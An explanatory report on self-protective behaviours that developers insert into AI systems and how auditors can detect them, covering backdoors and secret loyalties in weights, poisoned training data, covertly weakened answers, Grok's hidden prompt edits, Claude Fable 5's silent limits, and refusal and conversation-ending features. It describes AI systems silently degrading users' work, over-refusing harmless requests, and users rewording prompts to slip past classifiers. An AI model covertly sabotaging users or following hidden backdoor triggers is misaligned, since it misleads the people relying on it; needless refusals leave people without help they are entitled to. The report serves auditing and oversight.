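# Developer-inserted self-protective behaviours in AI systems, and how to detect them before deployment

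## What these behaviours are and where developers can put them

Self-protective behaviours are those a developer adds to an AI system to defend the model, the service or the company against users. The usual forms are mild, such as a chatbot declining to repeat its instructions or ending a conversation with someone who keeps insulting it. A developer can also make an assistant report its user, give a suspected competitor deliberately poorer answers, or damage the user's work. Users would like to know when this has happened to them, and buyers and regulators would like to know before a system goes into use. How much anyone can find out depends on where in the system the behaviour is and who put it there.

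Chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models. In its research on detecting tampered models, Microsoft divides such a model into weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces, and the code that uses them to generate text. A finished product adds much more software around the model. The developer may be the company that trained the model or a business that rents it and builds a product on it, and each controls different parts.

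Suppose a parcel company rents a model and runs a customer-service assistant on it. Someone wants the assistant to give worse help to customers who swear at it, with shorter replies and no mention of the refund form for lost parcels. That rule could go in six places, and the customer would see much the same reply in each case.

### Effect, disclosure and authority

Self-protective behaviours differ in what they do to the user. Refusing a request or ending a conversation leaves the user without help but aware of it. An assistant can send a report to somebody else and still give the user a good answer. Weakening an answer is in one way worse than refusing, because the user acts on something that only looks like help. A customer who is refused help can phone the parcel company, but one who gets a polite, incomplete reply may conclude that no refund is available. Retaliation adds harm to the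 withholding of help, for example by cancelling the customer's next delivery.

A behaviour is covert if nobody tells the affected user about it when it happens, whether or not a document somewhere mentions it. A line in the parcel company's terms saying that abusive customers may receive reduced service is not enough, because it tells the public that the practice exists but doesn't tell a customer that a particular reply left something out. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards of this sort. It announced them in a technical document, but users could not see when they were active, and Anthropic replaced them within days. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points out that people who cannot see that a system has flagged them cannot complain about false positives (harmless requests wrongly flagged), so the developer loses complaints that would have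 helped correct the mistakes.

Self-protective behaviours also differ in who authorised them. A behaviour may be company policy, an unreviewed edit by a well-meaning employee (roughly xAI's explanation for one 2025 change to the instructions of its chatbot Grok), or the work of an employee with a grudge. It may even come from an outsider who got a change accepted. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way round the model's safety rules. This was not a self-protective behaviour, but one could be inserted the same way.

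Banerjee and Aarne want AI systems free from "secret or unauthorized modifications", a phrase that also covers changes that are secret but authorised. Authorisation is harder to judge when the change comes from senior leaders, who, as Banerjee and Aarne note, can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. If the head of the parcel company quietly orders the rule about swearing and nobody else reviews it, people could disagree about whether it is company policy. An investigator does better to ask whether the change went through the normal review for such changes.

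### The six places

The deepest place a developer can put such a behaviour is the model's weights, usually through the training data. The parcel company could fine-tune its model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) on chats in which agents gave swearing customers curt answers and left out the form. The model would learn to do the same, but the finished file would contain no sentence stating the rule. A trained-in behaviour that appears only under a particular condition is a backdoor, and the condition (here, swearing) is its trigger. A secret loyalty is less narrowly specified than a backdoor. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) uses the term for a model that covertly advances one party's interests while appearing to work normally, under flexible conditions and by means that need not be fixed in advance.

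Behaviour in the weights leaves traces in the training data, the records of the training run, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Outsiders can plant text on the public web that may end up in pre-training, the first and largest stage, but they cannot control whether it survives filtering. The datasets for later stages are mostly private, so poisoning them usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude tampering with the weights fairly easy to catch, because setting many of them to zero is easy to see in the weights, and adding random noise makes the model's error rate rise sharply compared with the logged checkpoints.

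They worry more about someone swapping in a different model, and their remedy is a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. A matching checksum shows that the file in use is the approved one, but it will also match if the bad examples were added to the training data before the model was approved. Usually only the company that trained the model has all this material. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to examine, but they seldom publish the training data.

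The easiest place to put such a behaviour is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's messages. A developer can do it in a minute with one sentence, such as "Keep replies to abusive customers short and do not bring up refunds." Anyone at the company who can open the prompt can read it. If the company keeps its prompts under version control, software that records every edit to a file, there will be a record of the wording, the date and the account that made the change. If staff edit the live prompt through an admin page that keeps no history, the evidence disappears when somebody deletes the line.

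A safeguard classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers, and its labels determine whether a restriction applies. The parcel company could use one to score every message for abuse and send high-scoring messages to a fallback, a less capable model that was never given the refund rules. The assistant's weights and prompt would then contain nothing about abuse. Real products can depend heavily on this layer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights and differ in the safeguards around them. Classifiers tend to leave good records because other software has to act on their labels, and the staff who run them can look up which requests were flagged. The developer decides what users are told. Anthropic's apps name the model that answered after a fallback, and its API, the interface for other software,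 returns a reason code when a request is blocked. The parcel company could run the same system without such notices.

Serving-time interventions are harder to reconstruct afterwards. In these, the developer changes something while the model is producing an answer and leaves the stored weights alone. The software might add a sentence to the prompt for one customer, load a small set of supplementary weights for flagged requests only, or apply a steering vector, which is a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal state to push it in some direction, such as towards brevity. An auditor who later examined the stored model and the official system prompt would find no sign of the intervention in either. The evidence is in the serving code, its settings, and the request logs if they were set to record the intervention. The engineers who run the servers can check these, but the parcel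 company can't if it rents the model from a company that runs the servers itself.

A developer could also put the rule in the ordinary software around the model. For example, a programmer could make the assistant's tool for looking up refund options return an empty list for accounts with a note about abuse. The model would then report that no options are available, which is correct given what it received. Any software engineer with access to the source code can find this rule, along with the change history and the name of whoever approved it. Microsoft treats tampering with code as a well-understood risk and malware scanning as part of the first line of defence. However, a scanner would probably miss this rule, because code that returns an empty list under some condition looks like normal business logic.

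Account enforcement applies to the customer rather than to a single conversation. The company can warn customers, limit their messages, put them in a slower queue or suspend them. This leaves a dated entry on the account, perhaps with a reason, that abuse staff can open. The entry still applies in the customer's later conversations, including polite ones, so a tester using a new account will miss its effect.

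### Inserted, emergent and accidental behaviour

All of that assumes somebody put the behaviour there. If a customer swears and the reply omits the refund form, the omission could be inserted, meaning that somebody chose it. It could also be emergent, meaning that it arose in training without anyone intending it, perhaps because the model learned from support chats in which human agents were often short with rude people. Or it could be an ordinary error, such as the refund tool timing out. Some cases are mixed. If a customer quotes a driver's insult and the abuse classifier flags the customer, somebody inserted the mechanism but didn't intend it for that customer.

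A tester can distinguish some of these explanations by sending the same complaint, with the same details, fifty times politely and fifty times with swearing. If the form goes missing about equally often in both sets, swearing is not the cause. If it goes missing only in the rude set, something in the system responds to swearing. That could be a rule, but it could equally be a habit learned from impatient human agents, or a bug in which a profanity filter deletes the sentence containing the parcel number. Sending more messages of the same kind will measure the effect more precisely but won't show whether anyone intended it. The test also depends on the tester thinking to try swearing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions,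 guarantee that none exists.

In November 2026, users accused Claude of deliberately spoiling machine-learning projects. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports that one developer, posting as Astropulse, offered as evidence a comparison between a model that Claude had overseen for 24,000 training steps and one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Gemini also reviewed the developer's other projects and, by the developer's account, found "active decisions" to slow the tools down. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, answered that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and that Claude makes mistakes which other agents can find. The comparison cannot settle whether Claude sabotaged the work, because two training runs can differ for dozens of reasons. Gemini's review cannot settle it either, because an opinion about Claude's motives from another model is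 only that model's output.

*Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) offers another explanation. Companies now build models to keep working without asking, so the models make many choices that users didn't request, and users who dislike those choices see incompetence or malice. In Breunig's experiments, Claude silently changed several variables between runs. GPT and GLM models, from OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, caused similar trouble, and Breunig says that even models with their guardrails removed had the same problem. Instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed it. These results are decent evidence against deliberate sabotage in Breunig's case, since a hidden restriction specific to Anthropic would not affect rivals' models, and an instruction about method would be unlikely to remove it. They are little help in judging Astropulse's case. Breunig had seen no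 complete logs or repeatable experiments from the accusers.

However, Anthropic said in the launch post for Claude Fable 5.2, which Breunig quotes, that it had held back certain AI-research abilities during training. Poor results in those areas are therefore expected under the published policy and are not evidence of a further, secret one.

Asking the model does not help much either. Breunig observes that a model confronted by an annoyed user will almost always apologise, even for a good decision. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced them. If the parcel assistant "admits" that it was told to punish rude customers, the admission is a reason to read the system prompt.

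Casper and colleagues note that datasets and training details can help trace a risk to an intentional choice. In the parcel case, a dated line in the prompt's edit history would settle in a minute the question that a hundred test messages left open. Finding no such line is weaker evidence, because the behaviour could have been added somewhere the company keeps no edit history.

### Kinds of access

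What an investigator can establish therefore depends on the access the developer grants. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, an auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and study outputs. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights and activations (the numbers inside the model as it works) and train it further to see what surfaces. Grey-box access covers the many partial arrangements in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers the development process, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. For developer-inserted behaviour, it should also include the change history and the chance to question staff.

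*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that black-, grey- and white-box access are cumulative, each including the one before, while outside-the-box access is separate from all of them. An auditor with only the parcel assistant's complete weights could examine just one of the six places, missing the prompt, the classifier, the serving code, the refund tool and the account notes. An auditor with only the change history might find the offending line and its author within an hour, but still not know how often the model followed it. Black-box testing has the great advantage of covering the whole product at once, but, as Casper and colleagues observe, a tester cannot study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system.

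White-box access is most useful when the behaviour is in the weights and the trigger is something no tester would think to type. Microsoft has built a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from a model's files. Outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through an API, because it needs those files.

Proposals for outside testing often combine different kinds of access into single levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box with substantial information, and white-box with comprehensive information. These levels suit capability testing but work less well for finding inserted behaviour. An outsider at the lowest level gets neither the weights nor the records, even though a prompt's edit history would often be safer to share than the weights and more informative.

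In practice, developers decide how much access outsiders get. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that third-party access was often limited to queries through an API. It lists only a few other things that developers had granted: some non-public documents, the models' written reasoning, variants without the usual refusals, private assurances from companies about specific claims, and a single staff interview. Developers' own teams have the deepest technical access, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that they still miss behaviour that users and outside researchers encounter and controlled tests never bring out. In the parcel case, the customer has the reply, the parcel company has the prompt and the refund tool, and the company that rents out the model has the weights and the server logs.

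## Confirmed cases in released AI products

A user's suspicion is confirmed when someone with access to the prompt, code or records backs it up. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, confirmed two cases in 2025 involving its chatbot Grok, and Anthropic confirmed one in 2026 involving Claude Fable 5. xAI said both Grok changes were unauthorised, while Anthropic's was company policy, stated in an official document.

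### Grok's instruction to ignore critical sources

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025 and promoted it as a model devoted to finding the truth. Within a week, users were asking it who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network, and getting it to show the system prompt behind its answers. The prompt contained the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

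Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led engineering at xAI, confirmed on X that the line was real. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, because they thought it would help. He also said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. xAI did not say when the employee made the edit, but Grok 3 was only about a week old, so the line can't have affected that model for longer than that.

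The instruction was self-protective in a loose sense, since it shielded the company's owner and a political ally from unflattering answers. A user who hadn't read the prompt would have received a normal-looking summary with some of the evidence missing and no sign that it had been left out. The behaviour was therefore covert, even though anyone could read the prompt.

The case is so clear because the prompt was readable. Grok's replies alone might have shown that it seldom named Musk, but the sentence in the prompt made the reason explicit. The prompt didn't show who had approved the instruction, and the public has only xAI's word for that.

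### Grok and "white genocide"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to users who tag it on X. Grok then began replying to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white people there are the targets of an organised campaign of racial killing. The replies were so out of place that users noticed them within hours, and Grok stopped posting them later that day.

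xAI published its explanation on 15 May. It called the change unauthorised, said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review for prompt changes. xAI named nobody and offered no motive. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had made similar claims in public, and that led to speculation about who was behind the edit. But sharing an opinion with an edit is poor evidence of having made it, and the records that could settle the question belong to xAI.

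Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to treat the claim as real. The instruction did exist, but according to xAI it was unauthorised. A model can sometimes repeat what is in its prompt, but it cannot check whether the person who wrote a line had permission to do so.

The May edit was not self-protective behaviour, because it did not defend the company against anyone. But someone with the same access could have added a line telling the model to give critics or competitors worse answers, which would have drawn far less attention. The edit also showed a gap in xAI's controls, since somebody got round the review process for prompt changes. In the February case, an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

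xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised further checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Publishing system prompts is useful, but being able to read the live prompt is more useful. In February, users read the instructions Grok was running on. A prompt published on GitHub is only a copy, so someone who can change the live prompt without review can leave the copy unchanged. Outsiders would notice the difference only if they could still get Grok to print its current instructions.

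### Claude Fable 5's invisible limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the launch post, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes, the company described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

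The 319-page system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, described a further restriction on requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building pre-training pipelines, setting up infrastructure for training across many machines, or designing machine-learning chips. Fable would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since rewritten the passage. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves much of the original and credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it.

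Anthropic gave prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which produces small supplementary weights) as examples of its methods. All three are applied at serving time, and each needs a prior step to select which requests get weaker answers. A customer who sent a question to Fable 5 would still have received an answer from Fable 5 under the usual name.

Anthropic expected the interventions to have little effect on the model's behaviour beyond making it less effective at frontier development, according to the original text quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Critics called this sabotage. Anthropic had described withholding ability, which is different from planting errors. The difference matters because a mediocre suggestion about a training pipeline wastes an afternoon, while a deliberate bug could ruin a run costing millions. However, users could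 not tell which they were getting, and a model made worse at a technical task may well make more mistakes in it.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limits could have affected a much larger share of those organisations' own requests. If they were average customers, they would have accounted for at most 0.1% of traffic, and around 30% of their requests would have received weakened responses. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all traffic, the figure would have been about 3%.

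Anthropic's stated motive was safety. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also work on people willing to break the terms. According to thezvi, Anthropic later clarified that it mainly had foreign adversaries in mind, against whom contracts and account bans do little.

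Commercial advantage could also explain the measure, and the two motives are hard to separate from outside. Interconnects, the newsletter of the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, described the measure as much more about Anthropic's competitive position than about safety. thezvi suspected a mixture of the two and thought both were legitimate. In the revised card, Anthropic calls the withdrawn measures "competitive use safeguards".

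Anthropic designed, tested and approved this change, estimated its reach and described it in an official document. Unlike the incidents at xAI, it did not result from a failure of prompt review, so stricter review of employees' edits would not have stopped it.

### The reversal

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the backlash began within hours of the release. It came from researchers who had long criticised Anthropic for keeping its models closed, but also from people who usually side with the company on safety and at least one former employee. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly.

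Anthropic backed down almost immediately. It told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On its developer account, it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. It also warned that users would see more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

Anthropic had also revised the system card by 11 June. On 12 June it took Fable 5 offline for all users because of unrelated US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The public could therefore have used the invisible version for about three days at most.

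The current card describes the new policy in its safeguards section, and a changelog at the front lists what Anthropic changed from the earlier version. Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models running with the first safeguards, saying it was no longer relevant. The footnote had appeared in the card's assessment of the risk that Claude might, of its own accord, undermine research at other AI developers. As thezvi observes, there was a tension between treating such behaviour as a danger in a model and deliberately limiting the model's help to the same developers.

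The changelog discloses the revision but doesn't reproduce the old wording. Readers have to rely on copies people made in June to see exactly what Anthropic first told its users.

### What the first version did to the model

The revised card still discusses the original safeguards in its model welfare section, where Anthropic looks for signs that its models might have something like distress. It describes those safeguards as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports two concerns from the development period.

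Early prototypes caused Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, to fail repeatedly in its reasoning. Anthropic described the model's reaction as apparent distress and compared the failures to "answer thrashing", in which a model keeps producing an answer it has just rejected. It then tracked outward signs of distress and readings from probes, which are detectors that read the model's internal activations. On those measures, the launched version caused no more apparent distress than leaving the model alone.

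The other concern was whether the safeguards went against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised objections, and Anthropic believes it had resolved the main ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible fallback but still had some concerns about it.

In *Fable and Mythos*, thezvi disputed the reassuring part, arguing that such interventions obviously distress Claude, that Anthropic had warning of this from the interviews, and that a finding of no increase shows a weakness in the measurements. thezvi may be right but offers no competing measurement, and whether these signs correspond to any feeling at all is an open question.

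The findings are also evidence about detection. A crude version of the intervention disturbed the model enough for its developers to see the damage in its reasoning. After further work, the effect no longer showed up on their distress measures. Those measures were not designed to catch hidden limits, so the finished version may still have been detectable. But the result suggests that auditors shouldn't assume a deliberately weakened model will look confused.

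The dates are also slightly uncertain. Anthropic writes that the prototypes caused trouble in "deployed" instances of Mythos 5 but does not specify who was using them, so some people, perhaps only Anthropic's own staff, may have worked with early forms of the safeguard before the public release.

### The case for keeping a safeguard invisible

Anthropic explained why it had originally chosen an invisible safeguard only when it reversed that choice. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement. According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer needs time to make it robust. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, with very few false positives, so the company could release the model sooner.

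Suppose an engineer at a rival company asks for help with a pre-training pipeline and sees a notice that Opus 4.8 has taken over. The engineer can reword the request and see whether the notice reappears, and a program can test thousands of wordings this way and keep those that work. With an invisible safeguard, the engineer gets a plausible answer every time and must work out whether Fable could have done better. For training code, this may take days of computing. The engineer also has no unrestricted copy for comparison, since only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.

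Some users quoted by thezvi reported, probably as a joke, that Fable would help with their research on the inner workings of models if they wrote "safety" every few words and never used "improve". The quotes illustrate the problem that both people with harmless projects and the people Anthropic wanted to stop could learn such tricks from visible notices.

A developer who shows the notices therefore has to flag many requests besides the ones it wants to block. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how Anthropic does this with its cybersecurity classifiers, which also block a margin of probably harmless requests so that someone who narrowly gets past them can do only harmless tasks. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

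That margin makes the model less capable for ordinary customers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks, Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials, and Opus 4.8 finished the work. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone, so the safeguards removed roughly two thirds of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. A narrow, silent limit affecting three requests in ten thousand would have left almost everyone with the better model, and thezvi concedes that, judged by outputs alone, it was the friendliest option compatible with what Anthropic wanted.

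thezvi adds that every AI company already suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, for instance by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. There is something to this. But a trained habit is in the model that everyone uses, and researchers can test for it and publish the result. Fable's limits switched on for particular requests, under rules only Anthropic knew. Two researchers could ask similar questions and get different treatment, and neither would find out.

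### The case against

The most practical objection to the first, hidden version of the safeguard is that users could not report mistakes they could not see. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it also told users how to contest a flag: a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down on the fallback in its apps, and an appeal form for API customers.

This also weakens the promise of very few false positives. Anthropic could check its detector on examples its staff had labelled, but the cases a company gets wrong are often ones it hasn't thought of. A low rate of complaints wouldn't show that false positives are rare, because users may not notice an invisible safeguard.

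Outsiders also could not have seen the limits expand. If Anthropic had widened the definition of frontier development, or an update had changed what the detector flagged, affected users would have noticed at most that Fable seemed worse at some things. With the visible version, a customer can run the same set of requests every month and count the fallbacks. After the original announcement, as thezvi notes, many people insisted online that the true rate must have been far above 0.03%. Without visible fallbacks to count, outsiders could confirm neither that claim nor Anthropic's estimate, which may have been accurate.

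Lambert worried in Interconnects that the practice might lead to a model that silently manipulates a workplace when it classifies the use of AI there as unsafe. Lambert stressed that Anthropic had not done this. A company that already has a detector and a way to change answers without users noticing would need to build little more to take that step. This does not make the step likely, but users have to rely on the company's restraint because they would have no evidence of their own.

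Hidden limits also reduce trust in answers the safeguard never touched. A researcher who gets a strange result from Fable can normally assume an ordinary error. Once the researcher knows that hidden limits exist, any disappointing answer about machine learning might also have been deliberately weakened. thezvi estimates that openly downgrading 0.3% of requests, ten times Anthropic's figure, would do much less harm than silently weakening 0.03% if that left a tenth or a half of organisations wondering whether they were affected. Those shares of organisations are guesses, but the reasoning holds over a wide range of them because the people who worry can far outnumber the people affected.

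Goldman recalls that developers had complained earlier in 2026 that quiet changes to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had made it worse. When users accused Claude of sabotaging their projects that November, Anthropic denied it but admitted to June's hidden limits, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026).

The robustness argument is also weakened by Anthropic's decision not to use silent limits for biology or cybersecurity, where it also expected determined people to probe its defences and where a successful bypass could do much more harm. If silent limits were justified anywhere, one would expect to find them there. Lambert asked why AI research didn't get an ordinary classifier with a visible downgrade, as the other areas did. Within two days Anthropic was promising one. A visible safeguard had been feasible all along, though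 it would have meant more false positives and perhaps a later release.

Making the fallback visible partly addressed all of these objections, and it lets the people affected know that they are being restricted. It did not address the complaint that Anthropic was restricting AI research at all. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would widen its lead. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted the company to drop this category of refusal altogether.

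### The cases nobody found

These cases became public in ways that a more careful developer or insider could have prevented. Users found the February instruction because xAI let them read the prompt. They noticed the May edit because Grok talked about South Africa in replies to posts about baseball. An instruction to slant only its answers about South Africa might have lasted much longer. Anthropic's safeguard was hard to notice in use, and people learned of it because the company had published a description of it.

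These cases provide very little evidence of how common such behaviour is. They are a minimum count, and no developer publishes how many prompt edits and serving-time changes it makes or how many of them work against users. Ranking companies by this count would also be a mistake, since xAI is on the list partly because it left its prompts readable, and Anthropic because it disclosed its policy.

The confirmed cases are also a biased sample of where developers put such behaviour. Two were in a system prompt, one was in serving-time interventions, and none were in a model's trained weights. Developers may seldom put such behaviour in the weights because a prompt is much easier to change. But behaviour in the weights would also be harder for users to find and easier for a company to pass off as an accident of training, so the same pattern would appear even if developers put it there fairly often.

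xAI's admissions establish that the edits happened, because the company had no reason to invent them. Its claims about who made the edits and who knew are weaker evidence, because xAI had the most to lose from a different answer. Anthropic's figure of 0.03% also comes from a company with a stake in the answer. An outside investigator with the edit history and the request logs could check these claims, but in all three cases the public got only a company statement.

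## Disclosed features that refuse, end conversations or report users

Developers also add self-protective behaviour openly. A company may announce that its chatbot can end a conversation, or that its staff report some threats to the police, so nobody has to search for a hidden rule. But users can't tell from an announcement how often the feature affects people who have done nothing wrong. A model that contacts the police on its own may also be doing something no developer asked for.

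### Ending conversations

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats in its consumer apps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude should do this only when the user explicitly asks, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect a persistently harmful or abusive user have failed. Anthropic also directs Claude not to end a chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

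After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it, but they can start another immediately, and their other conversations aren't affected. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose long conversations. The user can see that Claude has ended the chat and can send feedback about it, so the behaviour isn't covert, unlike the limits Anthropic first put on Fable 5.

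The feature grew out of a preliminary "model welfare" assessment that Anthropic ran before releasing Opus 4, which examined the model's self-reported preferences and its behaviour. Opus 4 strongly preferred not to engage with harmful tasks, such as writing sexual content about minors or helping someone plan large-scale violence. It showed what Anthropic called apparent distress when real users sought harmful content, and it tended to end harmful conversations in simulations where it could. These behaviours mostly occurred when users persisted after repeated refusals, which is the situation the feature covers. Anthropic deliberately added the ability to end conversations and the rules for using it, but the model was already inclined to end harmful ones.

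Anthropic's main reason for letting Claude end conversations was the model's possible welfare. It is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but Anthropic regards a way out of distressing conversations as an easy precaution in case it does. Anthropic also said, without elaborating, that the feature has some relevance to alignment and safeguards. Jackson (2025), in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*, suggested that the feature could complicate attempts to jailbreak the model (get round its safety rules). The effect is probably small, since an attacker can edit the last message and try again within seconds.

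The welfare evidence is open to the objection that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests like these, so one would expect the model to avoid them whether or not it feels anything. The precaution doesn't depend on settling that question, provided it does little harm. It has little effect on most people, and Anthropic expects the vast majority never to notice it. Mistakes are most likely to harm people who are abusive because they are in trouble. Someone who has been typing insults for an hour may be suicidal and never say so, and the exception for users at risk only protects them if the model recognises the risk. Anthropic's announcement contains no error rate for that judgement.

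*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates refusals on a five-level severity scale and puts ending the conversation at the most severe level, along with scolding the user and threatening escalation.

In June 2026 Anthropic's page about the feature still named only Opus 4 and 4.1, although the company had released several newer models. OpenAI has since announced a similar feature. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. That may be close to the opposite of Anthropic's rule, under which Claude should stay in the conversation if the user might be about to hurt somebody. Ending the chat stops the user from getting more help with a plan, but staying gives the model a chance to calm them down or point them to support. A company could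 defend either choice, and it ought to test which does more good before building it in.

### Refusing harmless requests

A plain refusal is milder than an ended conversation, and mistaken refusals are easier to measure. Jordan (2026) measured them in August 2026 as the first step of a larger experiment, reported in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Jordan took 5,914 harmless prompts from public test sets, most of them written to look dangerous, typically questions like how to kill a process on a computer. Six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each received every prompt once, in a fresh conversation. Two models, neither made by the tested model's company, judged each reply, and Jordan counted a refusal only if both judges called it one. Jordan separately logged exchanges that a company's safeguard classifier blocked.

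The models refused very little on the older test sets, except on OR-Bench-Hard, where a classifier blocked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Together they left nearly a quarter of these harmless requests unanswered. A developer who tested only the model would have seen the 6.2% and missed the classifier's blocks, which made up almost three quarters of the failures.

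These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because the prompts in such collections are chosen to provoke refusals, while most customers make ordinary requests, such as for recipes or spreadsheet formulas. The result does show that a recent, capable product can still get a large share of hard cases wrong, mainly because of the layer around the model.

Refusals are also inconsistent. Jordan sent each refused prompt four more times, leaving out the truly harmful ones, and every model answered some prompts on one try and refused them on another. This happened with 9 to 144 prompts, depending on the model. A single test can therefore miss a wrongful refusal, and support staff may be unable to reproduce one that a customer reports. Only one of the six models was a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the test later may be testing a different system.

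An average refusal rate can hide differences between groups of users. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models wrongly refused simple classification tasks when the prompt included a sociodemographic persona. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, refused 7.71% of the time when rating politeness and 13.18% when rating offensiveness. Alibaba's larger Qwen1.5-32B refused 11.86% and 17.27% on the same two tasks, but only 0.15% when judging how two sentences relate logically. A tester who tried only the logic task would have concluded that the personas hardly mattered. Newer versions usually refused less often, but Gemma was an exception. Its second generation refused far more than its first, so a developer can't assume that a good result for one version carries over to the next.

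In all these cases, the developers trained the models to refuse and added classifiers, but nobody chose to turn away these particular harmless requests. Such errors matter more when the system does something worse than refuse.

### Referrals to the police

An AI company's staff may read flagged conversations and pass some to the police. A model with access to email or a web browser may also report a user to the authorities itself, without any employee deciding that it should.

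At OpenAI, staff decide whether to refer a ChatGPT user to the police. The company disclosed this practice in August 2025, in a long post about ChatGPT and mental health. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the rule, under which a small trained team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer a case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, citing privacy. Many users were angry, and Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* pointed out that the company had buried the news in the middle of the post.

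Two months earlier, OpenAI had handled a case that later led it to change this process. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account of a user in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence, and that some of them saw an imminent risk and recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. According to DW, the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

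In a letter to Canada's AI minister that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had already loosened its criteria. A case could now qualify even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. OpenAI would have referred the June account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

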